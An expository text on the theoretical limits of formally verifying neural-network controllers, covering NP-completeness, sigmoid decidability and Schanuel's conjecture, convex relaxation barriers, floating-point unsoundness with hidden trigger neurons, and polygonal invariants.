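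The proof relies on counters that can grow without limit, whereas a car's position or speed stays within some range. Limiting the range does not restore decidability. Siegelmann and Sontag proved a similar result in 1991 for networks whose activation is a ReLU capped at 1. A counter c can be kept between 0 and 1 by storing it as 2⁻ᶜ, so that adding 1 to c halves the stored number and subtracting 1 doubles it. But this requires unlimited precision. In the standard 64-bit format, the stored number becomes 0 once c exceeds 1,074, and slight sensor noise would corrupt the count much earlier. The theorem rules out a universal method, but it is weak evidence about any particular controller.

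### The difficulty of a single pass

A one-step check avoids this problem because it covers only one pass through the network. For ReLU networks and linear constraints, the check is decidable, but Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete. This means that every violation has short evidence that a computer can verify quickly, and that deciding whether a violation exists is at least as hard as every other problem with this property.

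Katz and colleagues used the violating input itself as evidence, but its real-valued entries may not have a short exact description. Sälzer and Lange closed this gap in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) by using the phase of each neuron as evidence. Once the phases are fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time.

The hardness proof translates logical formulas into networks. Bollig explains a version that starts from formulas such as "(A or B or not C) and ...", in which every clause has three parts. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "A or B or not C" becomes

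1 − ReLU(c − a − b),

which is 0 if A and B are false and C is true, and 1 in every other case. The network adds up these values, so its output equals the number of clauses exactly if all of them are true.

The inputs are real numbers, however, so the solver could cheat by choosing 1/2. The network therefore has an extra output for every input r:

ReLU(r − 1/2) + ReLU(1/2 − r) − 1/2.

This is the controller of the one-variable loop, shifted right and down, and it is 0 only for r = 0 and r = 1. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when all the extra outputs can be 0 while the sum equals the number of clauses.

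Unless P = NP, the worst-case running time of every exact method grows faster than any polynomial. A faster solver can handle larger networks, but each further increase in size may still add a great deal of running time. There is always a short proof that an unsafe network violates the property, but the shortest proof that a large network is safe could be too long to write down. Trained controllers are seldom the worst case, though, as the progress on the collision-avoidance networks shows.

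### An open question about exponentials

For networks with sigmoid or tanh neurons, nobody knows whether an algorithm for exact verification exists. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) connects this to a question Tarski raised in the 1950s about whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function.

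An algorithm for Tarski's problem would also verify these networks, because the exponential defines both sigmoid and tanh. The converse is more surprising, since the weights of a network are constants and it seems to offer no way to multiply two variables. Isac and colleagues add a third activation, NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1), and recover the logarithm. For r between 0 and 1,

ln r = σ⁻¹(r) − 2·tanh⁻¹(r) + NLReLU(r).

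A query can use the inverse of an activation by fixing a neuron's output and solving for its input. With the logarithm and its inverse, the exponential, a query can multiply positive numbers through x · y = e^(ln x + ln y). This construction needs all three activations, so networks with only sigmoids may be easier to verify. *Verisig* (2018) proves that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions.

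The difficulty is confirming that an expression with exponentials is exactly zero. If it is not zero, computing enough digits will eventually show this, but if it is zero, no number of digits can confirm it. Schanuel's conjecture says, roughly, that such expressions equal zero only for simple algebraic reasons. Macintyre and Wilkie proved that Tarski's problem is decidable if the conjecture is true, and Berarducci and Gallinaro reached the same conclusion by another route in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (2026). The conjecture is still open, and D'Aquino and Eterović still had to assume it in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (November 2026).

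*Verisig* argues that reachability for sigmoid networks becomes decidable if the verifier may relax every constraint by a small fixed amount. Isac and colleagues note that computing the range of a network's output to within a given error is NP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks. Checking a candidate invariant that has some slack therefore does not depend on Schanuel's conjecture.

### Convex regions for several neurons

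Many verifiers save time by enclosing the network in a convex region instead of splitting into cases. The triangle is the smallest such region for one ReLU, so a tighter relaxation must treat several neurons together. In the one-variable loop, y₁ = ReLU(x) and y₂ = ReLU(−x) always satisfy y₁ − y₂ = x. Two separate triangles don't enforce this equation, so at x = 0, for example, they allow y₁ = 1/2 and y₂ = 0, which a joint relaxation excludes.

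Joint relaxations still lose information between layers. Suppose a second layer computes w = y₁ − ReLU(y₁ − y₂), which is the smaller of y₁ and y₂. Neither is ever negative and one is always 0, so w is always 0. The network produces the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every convex region that contains both also contains their midpoint, (1/2, 1/2), where w would be 1/2. The verifier therefore cannot prove any upper bound on w below 1/2, even if it treats the second layer exactly.

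*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that this weakness is general and that such relaxations are incomplete regardless of the resources available. They become complete if the verifier also splits the inputs into convex pieces or rewrites the network into an equivalent one. In the example, splitting at x = 0 is enough because the possible pairs on each side form a straight line.

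A network's design also affects how precisely a relaxation can analyse it. According to *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023), every continuous piecewise-linear function of one variable can be encoded by a single-layer network that multi-neuron relaxations analyse exactly. This is another reason retraining or rewriting a controller can make it easier to verify.

The convex barrier means that case distinctions will remain necessary however much convex bounds improve. It does not limit incremental linearisation, whose lemmas already distinguish cases.

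### The network that actually runs

Most proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network rounds the result of every operation, so its output can depend on the order of the operations. For example, in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0 because the format cannot represent 10¹⁶ + 1, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1.

An attacker can exploit this by adding a neuron that computes ReLU(1 − s), where s is the result of the sum. Over the real numbers, s is always 1 and the neuron always outputs 0, so a verifier can correctly prove that it has no effect. On a machine that adds the numbers in the first order, the neuron outputs 1 and can switch on completely different behaviour.

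Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of the operations used to run them. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results under their attacks, including ones that correctly bound the network's output over the real numbers. They argue that guarantees for the deployed network take considerably more computation, because the proof has to cover every order of operations the hardware may use.

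Rounding errors can also invalidate a verifier's guarantee for networks without a hidden trigger. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) reports this for image classifiers trained to be robust. It suggests modelling floating-point arithmetic in the proof or using quantised networks, which avoid the problem by computing with a limited set of whole numbers.

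For an ordinary controller, an invariant with slack can hold despite small rounding errors. If the action in the one-variable loop is wrong by at most ε, the invariant |x| ≤ 1/2 holds for any ε up to 1/2, while the candidate |x| ≤ 1 fails for every positive ε. The engineer still needs a reliable value of ε for the actual hardware. An SMT solver that computes with exact fractions does not provide one, since it avoids only its own rounding errors.

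### Controllers that read camera images

Formal methods start from a formal model of the system, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*. For a controller that reads position and speed, the model contains the formula u = N(x). If the controller reads a camera image instead, the formula becomes u = N(g(x)), where g maps the state of the world to the image. Nobody can write down g for a real road, where light, weather and traffic change.

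Treating g as an uninterpreted function, as incremental linearisation does with products, would be sound, but it would let the solver pair any state with any image, such as a car at the edge of the road with a picture taken from the middle. The method could not test such a counterexample or refine the abstraction because, unlike with multiplication, it has no true value to compare with and no source of lemmas.

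An engineer can replace g with a second network that generates images from states, much as Wu and colleagues used a generator to alter photographs. This restores a complete formula, but the proof covers only the images the generator can produce. The engineer can also assume a bound on the perception error, as in the crosswind example, and prove safety under that assumption, which then needs other evidence, such as tests on real images. This limit applies to every method that needs a formula for the loop.

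### Invariants that straight lines cannot describe

One limit belongs specifically to methods that build invariants from linear inequalities, and it appears even in a linear system. Suppose the plant oscillates without friction and the controller does nothing while the state is safe. Each step then rotates the state around the origin, for example by

x' = 0.6x − 0.8y and y' = 0.8x + 0.6y.

The loop starts at (1, 0) and is safe as long as x ≤ 1.1. It never leaves the circle of radius 1, so x² + y² ≤ 1 is an inductive invariant. But no finite combination of linear inequalities is an inductive invariant.

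To see why, suppose that a region made of finitely many polygons were an inductive invariant, and consider the circle centred on the origin that passes through the region's furthest point. Rotating by this angle, about 53.13 degrees, never returns a point to where it started, so a run that starts on the circle comes arbitrarily close to every point on it. The polygons, including their edges, would therefore have to cover the entire circle. They would then extend beyond it, which contradicts the choice of the furthest point. A looser safety limit would not help. A rotation by 45 degrees, however, has a regular octagon as an invariant.

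Incremental linearisation would still fail if the quadratic invariant were supplied by hand. The rotation keeps x² + y² exactly constant, so the one-step check has no slack anywhere on the circle. Any finite set of tangent lemmas leaves a small error at most points, which the solver can use to construct another spurious violation. An exact solver, however, can prove the check by algebra.

A controller that damps the motion removes the difficulty. If each step also shrinks the distance from the origin by 1%, a regular polygon with 23 sides is an inductive invariant, and one that contains the starting point fits easily within the limit of 1.1. The quadratic invariant then has slack too, so finitely many tangent lemmas can prove it. With less damping, the polygon needs more sides, about 70 if each step shrinks the distance by 0.1%.
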